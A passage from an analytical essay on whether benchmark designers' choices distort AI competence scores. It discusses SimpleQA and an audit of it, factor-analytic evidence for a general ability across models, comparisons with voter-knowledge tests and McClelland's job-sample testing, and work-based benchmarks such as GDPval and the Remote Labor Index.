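Short factual questions seem to be the hardest case for these critics, because a date is right or wrong whatever anyone values. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions created at OpenAI to test whether models answer correctly from memory and hold back when they should. One question asks which American TV station first showed a Canadian reality series, and another asks what day a Carrie Underwood album went gold.

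OpenAI hired people to write questions that each had a single, indisputable answer that would not change. A question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, had to ask for the city or the company, because otherwise "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writer gave a web page as evidence, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. The writers also had to discard any question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and from the disagreements the team estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's answers were faulty.

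These rules make scoring easy, but they exclude questions whose answers experts disagree about, questions with several good answers, and questions for which the evidence exists only in people's memories. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and nearly a third of the answers are dates.

Even when the facts are undisputed, the choice of scoring rule depends on how bad one thinks a wrong answer is. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. OpenAI's headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model got right and the share it got right among those it tried. GPT-4o led on that score, 38.4 to 35.0.

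Wei and colleagues also describe an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of half a point, GPT-4o would have scored 7.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 10.9. On their figures, Claude scores higher than GPT-4o whenever the penalty is more than about 0.38 of a point. Someone checking drug doses would want a much larger penalty, while someone playing a pub quiz might want none.

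A defender of SimpleQA could borrow Ahlstrom-Vij's reply to Lupia and argue that a model that knows many obscure facts nobody needs, such as when the album went gold, probably knows many useful ones too. Wei and colleagues are more cautious. They say that SimpleQA covers only short questions with one verifiable answer, and that they don't know whether models that score well are also accurate in longer writing. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, uses a broader label, listing a revised version of SimpleQA under the heading "Factuality".

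### The Colombian municipalities

Zahra, Sk and Chung audited all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in *Whose Facts Count?* (September 2026) and found that 117 of them, or 2.70%, ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. SimpleQA has nearly as many of these questions as it has questions about video games.

The cluster of 128 questions on Colombia makes the benchmark look more international than it is. Zahra and colleagues counted 362 questions about the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most of the world's people live. Without the Colombia questions, 234 remain, or 5.41% of the test.

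Zahra and colleagues trace the founding-date questions to one contributor, which is probably right but is an inference. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google had noticed the cluster a year earlier and counted 119 questions in it (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). They too suspected a single writer, and noted that OpenAI had not released information about who wrote which question. They blamed the cluster on badly designed incentives for the writers.

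Founding dates suit SimpleQA's rules well because each municipality has one official date, the date won't change, and models often get it wrong. A question writer who noticed this could reuse the same question for town after town. So the cluster is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI thought Colombian local history was important to a model's competence. It is better evidence that one person's habits can shape a test when supervision is loose, and that strict rules about the form of a question don't ensure a sensible mix of subjects.

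The cluster is only 2.7% of the questions, so it could move a model's overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, and only if the model got the whole cluster right and every other question wrong, or the reverse. Haas and colleagues cut the test from 4,326 questions to 2,664 by removing questions that shared a source page or closely resembled one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.1 to 54.4. They kept harder questions where they had a choice, so even that small drop may not be due to the duplicates.

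### Auditing the audit

Zahra and colleagues also scored every question with a six-part rubric based on culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition in which evaluators ask whose knowledge and values an evaluation represents. Each question gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each part, and more points mean a worse fit with other cultures' ways of knowing.

| What the rubric penalises | Average points (out of 2) | Questions with any points |
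|---|---|---|
| Assuming a Western frame of reference | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| Relying on evidence in English | 1.00 | 100% |
| Demanding a single answer | 0.29 | 24.0% |
| Crediting individuals rather than groups | 0.07 | 6.7% |
| Ignoring the Global South or seeing it through a colonial lens | 0.08 | 7.9% |
| Excluding oral or community knowledge | 0.18 | 12.9% |

The average total was 1.78 out of 12. The researchers then wrote a counter-benchmark of 50 questions about subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. It averaged 0.64, which they describe as nearly three times lower.

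Most of that difference comes from the row about English. The abstract says that every SimpleQA question "requires English-language archival verification". But according to a note to the rubric, every question received the middle score of 1, which the researchers define as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". A question that required English sources should have received 2. They explain that a few questions have sources in other languages. Nearly half of the links to Wikipedia in other languages (72 of 159) go to Spanish pages about Colombian municipalities, the cluster they criticise.

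All 50 questions in the researchers' counter-benchmark scored 0 on the same row, which accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap between the two tests. On the other five rows together, SimpleQA averaged 0.78 and the counter-benchmark 0.64, a small difference given that the researchers wrote their questions to do well on their own rubric.

The row about single answers also looks wrong. OpenAI required every question to have a single answer, yet only 24% of the questions received any points on this row. The simple automated procedure that did the first round of scoring seems to have missed most of what the row should count. As a check, two people separately scored 52 questions. That is about 1.2% of the benchmark, though the researchers call it a 10% sample. Even after the two scorers discussed their disagreements, they agreed less often than chance would predict on the rows about individuals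 and the Global South.

The rubric has designers too, and their values affect what it rewards. One of the benchmark's eight worst scores went to a question about the year Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry became Speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly. Someone who wanted SimpleQA to be less American might add that sort of question. The rubric penalises it because the answer is a single date from a written record, but a Pakistani historian would presumably look it up there too. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics "would produce different findings" and describe their own backgrounds so that readers can take them into account.

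So I would put little weight on the rubric's scores and more on the simple counts of questions about Colombia and the rest of the Global South. The researchers also argue that adding countries to a benchmark doesn't change the rules about what can count as knowledge, and I find that persuasive without any numbers. For example, one SimpleQA question asks when the municipality of Sonsón was founded. It can test only the official date, which leaves out what people did there before anyone incorporated a municipality.

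Later benchmarks support them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) used questions that interested many users, which is a better reason for including a question than one writer's habit, but it still required Wikipedia to support every answer. When Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions with a more even mix of answer types, they dropped 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. They did this to respect the publishers, not because of which facts a model should know. Despite these changes, the top five of the 13 models they tested ranked in the same order as on the original benchmark.

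### How far the comparison with voters goes

Like the five standard questions about American politics, SimpleQA is a short test of settled facts chosen by a small group, and people read more into the scores on both than the designers claimed. For AI benchmarks, that group may be getting smaller. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and few experts can write those. They think that control over benchmarks brings power over how people describe AI progress.

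The comparison does not hold for who is harmed. A citizen whom researchers wrongly call incompetent has reason to complain, because other people may take her opinions less seriously. When a test score misrepresents a model's competence, it mainly harms the people who rely on it. Zahra and colleagues give the example of a teacher in the Global South who adopts an AI tool because of its ranking on a test that nobody designed with her students in mind.

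Models also differ from voters in that developers can train them to do well on the test, whereas few citizens study for a political survey. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that a slanted benchmark therefore has lasting effects. Good training data is expensive, and a developer gains nothing on a test of Western knowledge by collecting data about Asia or Africa. The model may then serve people there worse. Researchers who work on less widely used languages also suffer, because their progress doesn't show up on the leaderboards that attract attention and money. Branford and Kraft call these harms forms of oppression, but one can accept their account of the incentives without accepting that term. Measuring the size of the effect would require comparing models trained with different benchmarks in mind.

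A slanted benchmark harms the person choosing a model only if it leads them to a worse choice. Suppose a school in Dhaka wants help with history lessons and picks the model with the best SimpleQA score. If that model is also the best on the history of Bengal, the school has chosen well, though it may still expect more accuracy than it gets. But if another model is better on Bengal, relying on the benchmark has led the school to a worse choice, and its pupils get less accurate help.

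The school can run its own test more easily than a political scientist studying voters can. A history teacher could write 50 questions from the syllabus and try them on several models in an afternoon. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how often the model that scores highest on one set of questions is outscored on another.

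## The view that a general ability makes the choice of items matter little

Some researchers think that test-takers differ mainly in one broad ability, which any reasonable set of questions will measure. The designers' tastes would then change everyone's scores but have little effect on who comes first. If models that know more about most subjects also know more about Bengal, the teacher in Dhaka could save an afternoon. Researchers have made the case for a general ability in both voters and AI models, with a good deal of data to support it.

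### Generalists and specialists

Delli Carpini and Keeter asked whether citizens are "generalists", who know about politics as a whole, or "specialists", who know about the parts that concern them. If most people are specialists, researchers need a separate scale for each part. Using 18 questions from their 1989 survey, they fitted statistical models that assumed different numbers of underlying kinds of knowledge. A model with only one kind fitted well, with a coefficient of determination of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Their best model had five kinds and reached 0.98, which they considered a marginal improvement.

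The five kinds were issues, institutions, public figures, parties, and subjects of special concern to women. Correlations between them ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.785, so people who knew a lot about one usually knew a lot about the others. Delli Carpini and Keeter concluded that questions about one area of national politics give a reasonably good, though not ideal, measure of the rest. They expected exceptions for narrow subjects such as the tax code.

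The law professor Ilya Somin relied on such correlations in a paper on voter ignorance during the 2004 election campaign. He used 31 questions from a national survey in 2000 and argued that people who did well on them probably knew more about other political matters. The average respondent got 14.4 right. Somin then dropped five questions he thought had little value, including the home states of George W. Bush and Al Gore, and the average became 11.5 out of 26, almost the same proportion. But the share of people he classed as "know-nothings", who did no better than guessing, rose from about 25% to 34%. So even if a general ability keeps people in roughly the same order, the choice of questions can change how many fall below a cutoff.

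A scale could also measure a general ability that is unimportant. The economist Bryan Caplan argued against Lupia that the political knowledge scale measures something important. In *How Egalitarianism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, he cited research by Scott Althaus and others on information effects, in which better-informed people held systematically different policy views from less informed people of similar backgrounds. If the usual questions measured only an interest in trivia that professors like, it would be odd for the answers to predict differences in policy views among otherwise similar people.

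Caplan added in *How Arthur Lupia Changed My Mind* that serious researchers rarely call a particular fact necessary, and claim only that knowledge raises the probability of voting correctly. Lupia had also complained about careless marking, such as an answer key that treated "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom" as a wrong description of Tony Blair. Caplan replied that such errors strengthen his case, because they put some informed people among the low scorers and some uninformed people among the high scorers, which makes the two groups' opinions look more alike than they are.

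Caplan is right about random errors, but a test that consistently favours one kind of knowledge is a different problem, because another kind may be associated with the opposite opinion. Barabas and colleagues found this for approval of President Bush.

### Why a single ability fixes the order

Psychologists have a simple formula for a test that depends on one ability. Suppose each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

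P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is a positive number that sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as ability moves further above difficulty.

The table shows the results for two models with abilities 1 and 2 when a = 1.

| Difficulty of the question (b) | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 2 |
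|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 99% |
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

A designer can make both models look incompetent or excellent by choosing hard or easy questions. But the model with ability 2 has the better chance on every question, because P rises with θ when a is positive. Its expected score is therefore higher on every test, whatever the subjects and however the questions are weighted. The only exceptions are questions where a is negative, which able test-takers get wrong more often than weak ones. A faulty answer key can produce such a question.

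Luck can still put the weaker model ahead on a given test. On ten questions of difficulty −3, both models would get full marks about 78% of the time, so the test would seldom show which was better. With enough questions of a suitable difficulty, the stronger model would almost always score higher.

The guarantee fails once answers depend on two abilities. Suppose θ₁ is skill at coding, θ₂ is skill at interpreting images, and a₁ and a₂ are how much a question depends on each:

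P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Model A has a coding ability of 2 and an image ability of 1, and model B has the reverse. On a pure coding question of difficulty 0 (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0), A has an 88% chance of answering correctly and B has a 73% chance. On a matching image question, the chances are reversed. If a test contains only these two types of question, the model that is better at the more common type should score higher, so the designers' choice of mix determines which model wins.

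They can't do this if one model is better at both skills. A big lead in one skill can also make up for a small deficit in the other. If A were 2 points ahead in coding and half a point behind on images, B would have the better chance only on questions that depended on images more than four times as much as on coding. How much the choice of items matters therefore depends on how uneven real models' abilities are.

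### One factor in benchmark scores

Researchers investigate this with factor analysis. They put scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, and look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce those correlations. A general factor, like Spearman's *g*, accounts for much of the correlation among all the tests. To decide how many factors are real, they often compare them with factors from a same-sized table of random numbers.

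David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied the method to 591 language models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. A statistical model with only that factor didn't fit the data well, so they added a weaker factor for tests of specialised knowledge, reading and writing.

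Other collections of tests have given similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models in six creative domains, reports one factor with 81.5% of the variance. In human mental tests, the first component usually accounts for 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Differences in overall level therefore seem to explain a larger share of the variation among these models than among people.

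Some researchers have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting text). A later study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks found eight. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) attributes such disagreements partly to the rules researchers use to decide how many factors to keep.

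Zhu's own analysis is more recent, and he fixed those rules in advance. He used scores that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026 for 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. His rule kept only one factor. When he extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared.

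He also tried to predict scores on one benchmark from scores on the other eleven. He was most interested in four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work or the use of software tools. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance in these scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance with the type of statistical model that predicted best, while with another type the simple average predicted better than the three factors.

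If scores are this predictable, evaluators can skip some of the tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and finds that two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of the pattern in the scores. The system built on this finding fills in missing scores, but it is unreliable for a model whose strengths are unlike those of any other model in the table. The choice of benchmark is likely to matter most for such models.

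### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale for comparing models that have never taken the same test. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the others at Google DeepMind. They use almost the same formula as above, but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

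score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, with its reasoning setting on high, has 2.65.

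With one number per model, the formula accounts for 86.4% of the variance in scores. The remaining 13.6% includes measurement error, differences in how people ran the tests, and real specialisation. The average squared error implies a typical miss of about ten percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate the researchers estimated.

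Some of the prediction errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This resembles the example with models A and B. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity.

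The researchers also checked how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by dropping some at random and refitting the scale 100 times. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. So the overall trend doesn't depend on a few tests. However, the researchers didn't report how often individual models changed rank, and every subset came from the same 38 benchmarks, which they think lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

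Even how questions are grouped into benchmarks affects the scale. If someone split one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, its questions would count about twice as much. Ho and colleagues suggest working with answers to individual questions instead, but these answers aren't public for many benchmarks. Epoch AI continuously updates a version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

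### Newer models are better at nearly everything

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, the best readers tend to be the fastest runners, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the connection may almost disappear. A general factor in AI could arise in the same way, because developers keep releasing models that are larger and better trained than the last.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in a large public leaderboard is mostly a stand-in for model size. People have nothing like a parameter count, so the methods psychologists developed for them don't adjust for it. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

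The makers of the newest models seldom publish their models' sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 versions, the drop is uncertain and could be zero. If the estimate is about right, a general factor still dominates among models of the same age, but less than in the raw scores. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone choosing between current models, because few buyers are comparing models from different generations, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

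Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The similarity of the last two figures is good evidence for a general ability. But benchmarks that cover many years of models tend to agree because almost any test would put GPT-2 below a model from 2025. And if scores followed a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 would still rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.

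Some evidence suggests that models have become more specialised. Krakauer found that the first component on four older benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group is too small to establish a change.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham considers two explanations for the general factor. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In his "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

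In the deep world, the best general model would probably also do best on a test about Bengal. In the contingent world, it might do no better than its rivals, because no developer had worked on the subject.

In Burnham's data, general capability captured about half the variance, and the next component was "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. He took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the pattern fits what people believed Anthropic was working on.

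### Gould's objection

Some political scientists have used factor analysis to defend knowledge tests. They argue that if the same people tend to answer all the questions correctly, the questions must measure general political knowledge. Boudreau and Lupia reply with a criticism of intelligence testing by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought the main error in factor analysis was reification, "the conversion of abstractions into putative real entities". Boudreau and Lupia conclude that a factor means something only if researchers had a credible theory for choosing the questions.

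In the 2015 survey of young Americans, knowledge of the five traditional facts was only weakly related to knowledge of victims of state violence. A researcher who asked only the traditional questions could have found a strong general factor without ever learning about the other kind of knowledge, because factor analysis can describe only the questions included in it.

It also cannot explain why the questions go together. Boudreau and Lupia describe an experiment in which people had one minute to answer each political question. Offering a dollar for each correct answer raised the average number correct by 11%, and by 32% among people who followed politics only some of the time. They had little chance to look anything up, so part of what the usual questions have in common is probably willingness to make an effort. Caplan responded that nobody pays real voters either, so the unpaid test is more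 realistic. That may be a good reason to use the test, but the score still mixes knowledge with effort, much as a general factor in AI may mix ability with model size and release date.

The objection shows only that the AI factor might change with different items, and that analysis of the existing items can't rule this out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly treats the single factor it finds as a sign that popular benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, results about the number of factors conflict because researchers don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as a sufficiently wide range of tests.

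### Subjects from a theory of human ability

One response is to choose items based on a theory, as Boudreau and Lupia recommend. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's first author, did this with a different group of colleagues in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To decide what that covers, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of factor analysis of human test results. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

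Hendrycks and colleagues test ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of an overall AGI score. This improves on collecting whatever questions are free online, because the designers can't drop a domain just because it is hard to test or their favourite model does badly on it.

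The definition's designers still had decisions to make. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition's ten domains with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities and notes that it leaves out six physical or sensory ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't specify how to adapt human tests for machines, how much weight to give each domain, or how to combine the results.

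Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that retained no new information between sessions would lose only the 10 points for long-term memory storage, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the published results with other averages, including the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores.

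The choice of average can change which system ranks higher, even when the items and answers stay the same. Suppose one system scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in memory storage, while another scores 75% in all ten. The first system is ahead on the ordinary average, 82 to 75, but the second is ahead on the geometric mean, 75 to 72.

The theory also describes differences between people, and models may differ from each other in other ways. Applying the definition to the 2024–2025 systems showed strong knowledge but severe weakness in long-term memory storage, a combination that would be very unusual in a healthy adult. This uneven profile doesn't contradict the evidence for a general factor, because every model could share the same weakness. But it is a reason not to read a high general score as competence at everything.

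### What would answer the objection

Psychologists have better evidence on this point than AI researchers do. Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, which found that the general factors from independently constructed sets of human tests correlated above 0.95. If designers working separately rank people in nearly the same order, their tastes can't matter much to the ranking.

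A similar study of AI would need questions written by people who don't usually design benchmarks. Nurses, mechanics and history teachers in several countries could each write a large test of what they know, without looking at existing benchmarks or checking which questions models get wrong. Researchers would give all the tests to models released within a few months of each other, so that general progress couldn't explain any agreement between the tests. They would then extract a general factor from each group's test and check whether these factors, and the one from the standard benchmarks, ranked the models in the same order.

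Some existing results partly support this view. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. Models that do well on one of these tests therefore usually do well on the others, but the Danish factor could still rank models differently from an English one.

Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with those whose results they hadn't. If the companies were improving only at the tests they advertise, models should look much more capable on the first group. The difference was 0.12 units, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and could easily have been chance. This gives some support to the general-ability view, although many benchmarks in the second group also come from AI enthusiasts and researchers.

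Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data, but he sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what that data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. And benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make exceptions to the general factor look more common than they are.

Giving every model some practice before the test would reduce the effect of familiarity. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes how to do this with a short round of extra training on the task. Rankings on related benchmarks that had disagreed became much more alike afterwards, so at least some of the disagreement came from how familiar each model was with the type of task. But a school in Dhaka will use a model as the developer released it, so it needs to know how the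 models rank without the extra training.

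## The view that competence should be measured by doing the task

On this view, a tester should choose a task and a standard of success, and then check whether the test-taker meets the standard, by whatever means. Someone hiring a van driver can ask the applicants to drive the van, without needing a theory of how many abilities people have. An applicant who can't explain how a gearbox works still passes if he drives safely. Lupia defined competence in much the same way. If the questions in a test only stand in for the task, the obvious way to remove the designers' taste is to replace the questions with the task.

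### Testing police officers

The Harvard psychologist David McClelland wanted to change how American colleges and employers selected people. In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), he describes a resident of a poor part of Boston who wants to join the police and has to take a three-hour intelligence test with words like "quell", "pyromaniac" and "lexicon". McClelland knew of no solid evidence that people who did well on such tests made better officers.

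He wrote that "the best testing is criterion sampling." The criterion is the performance the tester cares about, such as driving a car, and sampling it means having people do some of it. To select police officers, he would have testers follow officers around, list what they do, and draw exercises from the list. Any vocabulary on the test would be words officers need when they talk to people on their beat.

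He also thought testers could then be open about what was in the test. Psychologists kept the answers to analogy tests secret because a student could practise analogies without getting any better at schoolwork. Practising for a driving test makes someone a better driver, so there is no need to keep its contents secret.

McClelland's evidence against the usual tests was uneven. He compared only eight straight-A students from a class he had taught with eight who had barely passed, and couldn't tell the two groups apart by their careers 15 to 18 years later. He also cited a review of 50 years of research in which intelligence tests correlated 0.42 with how well people learned a job and 0.23 with how well they did it. He suspected that social class and supervisors' prejudices explained much of these correlations, but he didn't show it.

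Barrett and Depinet (1991), in *A reconsideration of testing for competence rather than for intelligence*, reviewed the research on five of McClelland's main claims, including the claim that aptitude tests don't predict success at work, and found only limited support for them. Their findings weaken his case against intelligence tests more than his case for tests like the driving test, where people do the task itself. For example, an employer with 500 applicants might sensibly start with a quick general test and still want to see the last ten do some of the work.

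McClelland saw problems with criterion sampling. If police officers generally discriminate against Black people, a tester who copied what officers do would copy the discrimination too. McClelland excluded discrimination because the law forbids it. He also refused to let supervisors define good police work, because a study in Chicago had found that the Black officers whom superiors rated highly tended to score high on deference, a pattern not found among white officers. Both decisions seem right, but a tester could not have reached them just by listing what officers do.

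McClelland also expected that testing people this way across all occupations would take thousands of tests. One training project had identified more than 50 separate skills for an apprentice woodworker, such as measuring angles and sharpening tools. The same project was excellent at listing the manual skills of a service station attendant, but it had no simple way to tell whether the attendant was pleasant to customers. McClelland therefore suggested also testing qualities that help in many jobs, such as patience and clear communication. That is reasonable, but it brings back some of the guesswork he wanted to avoid, because someone has to decide which broad qualities matter.

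### Voting again with all the information

In *Voting Correctly* (1997), Richard Lau and David Redlawsk applied the same principle to voters. They counted a vote as correct if the person would have cast it with full information. To test this, they ran mock elections with fictional candidates. Participants learned about the candidates by clicking on labels on a computer screen, such as "Walker's stand on defense spending", and then voted. Afterwards the researchers showed them everything that had been available about two of the candidates and asked whether they would still vote the same way.

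Boudreau and Lupia report that about 70% had voted correctly by one of the researchers' measures. A later paper, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk's *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, puts the figure at about two-thirds. Lau and Redlawsk continued this work for 15 years, and Rutgers University's profile *Richard Lau* gives a total of 750 participants.

Voters could use any shortcut that led them to the right candidate, and they didn't have to name the Chief Justice. The result is more encouraging than those from knowledge tests, but a voter who tossed a coin between two candidates would be right about half the time. People may also be reluctant to admit that they chose badly, which would make the figure too high.

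Participants did worse when they chose among four candidates instead of two, and when the candidates were similar. Shortcuts such as endorsements helped people who scored high on an index of political knowledge and interest, but made low scorers less likely to vote correctly. So the traditional questions may be somewhat useful, at least for predicting who can use a shortcut well.

Mock elections are slow and expensive, so Lau and Redlawsk devised another measure that works with ordinary surveys. They combine what a voter wants and which issues she thinks are important with experts' judgements of where the candidates stand, then work out which candidate suits her best. In the experiments, this calculation matched the voters' own judgements in just over 74% of cases.

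Both measures depend on what the researchers thought was relevant. "Full information" in the mock election meant everything shown on the screen. The survey version covers party, policies, social groups, the candidates' personalities and the president's record. Lau and Redlawsk let voters decide how much each consideration matters, which a knowledge test doesn't do, but voters can weigh only the considerations the researchers included.

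### Forty-four occupations

AI researchers have recently built several large tests based on McClelland's principle. One is OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces.

The designers started with the nine sectors that each made up more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations that earned the most in total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o classify every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. They selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

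People who had done these jobs supplied the tasks. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and their past employers ranged from Goldman Sachs to Walgreens. Each task pairs a request, often with reference files, with the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and each went through an average of five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

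To score the work, other members of the occupation rank two or more unlabelled products, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. OpenAI collected three attempts at each of the 220 tasks from each model, and three people judged each attempt. In October 2025 the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time.

Graders don't all value the same qualities. Two of them agreed on 71% of comparisons. Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. An accounting firm might therefore prefer GPT-5 despite its lower overall score.

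A model's work can also lose to a professional's and still be good enough to use. When OpenAI asked more professionals to rate GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if those ratings are typical, less than a fifth of all its work was unfit for use. OpenAI could therefore have reported a success rate of 39% or of more than 80%, depending on whether success meant winning the comparison or being usable.

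An employer might care more about time. Suppose a professional has the model try a task once, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is its win rate and H is the professional's time without help. Patwardhan and colleagues put H at 404 minutes and R at 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional but would have saved only about 11% of the time. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have cost time. These estimates treat every losing product as worthless, which is too harsh, but they leave out the cost of a disastrous mistake that nobody catches.

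### Two hundred and forty freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a test based mainly on jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded work that needs physical labour, a team or contact with the client. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser. That left 43 categories.

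They then hired 358 freelancers and paid them an average of $41 for each past project. After checking these and adding a few from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if most of them judge that it meets the brief equally well and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional.

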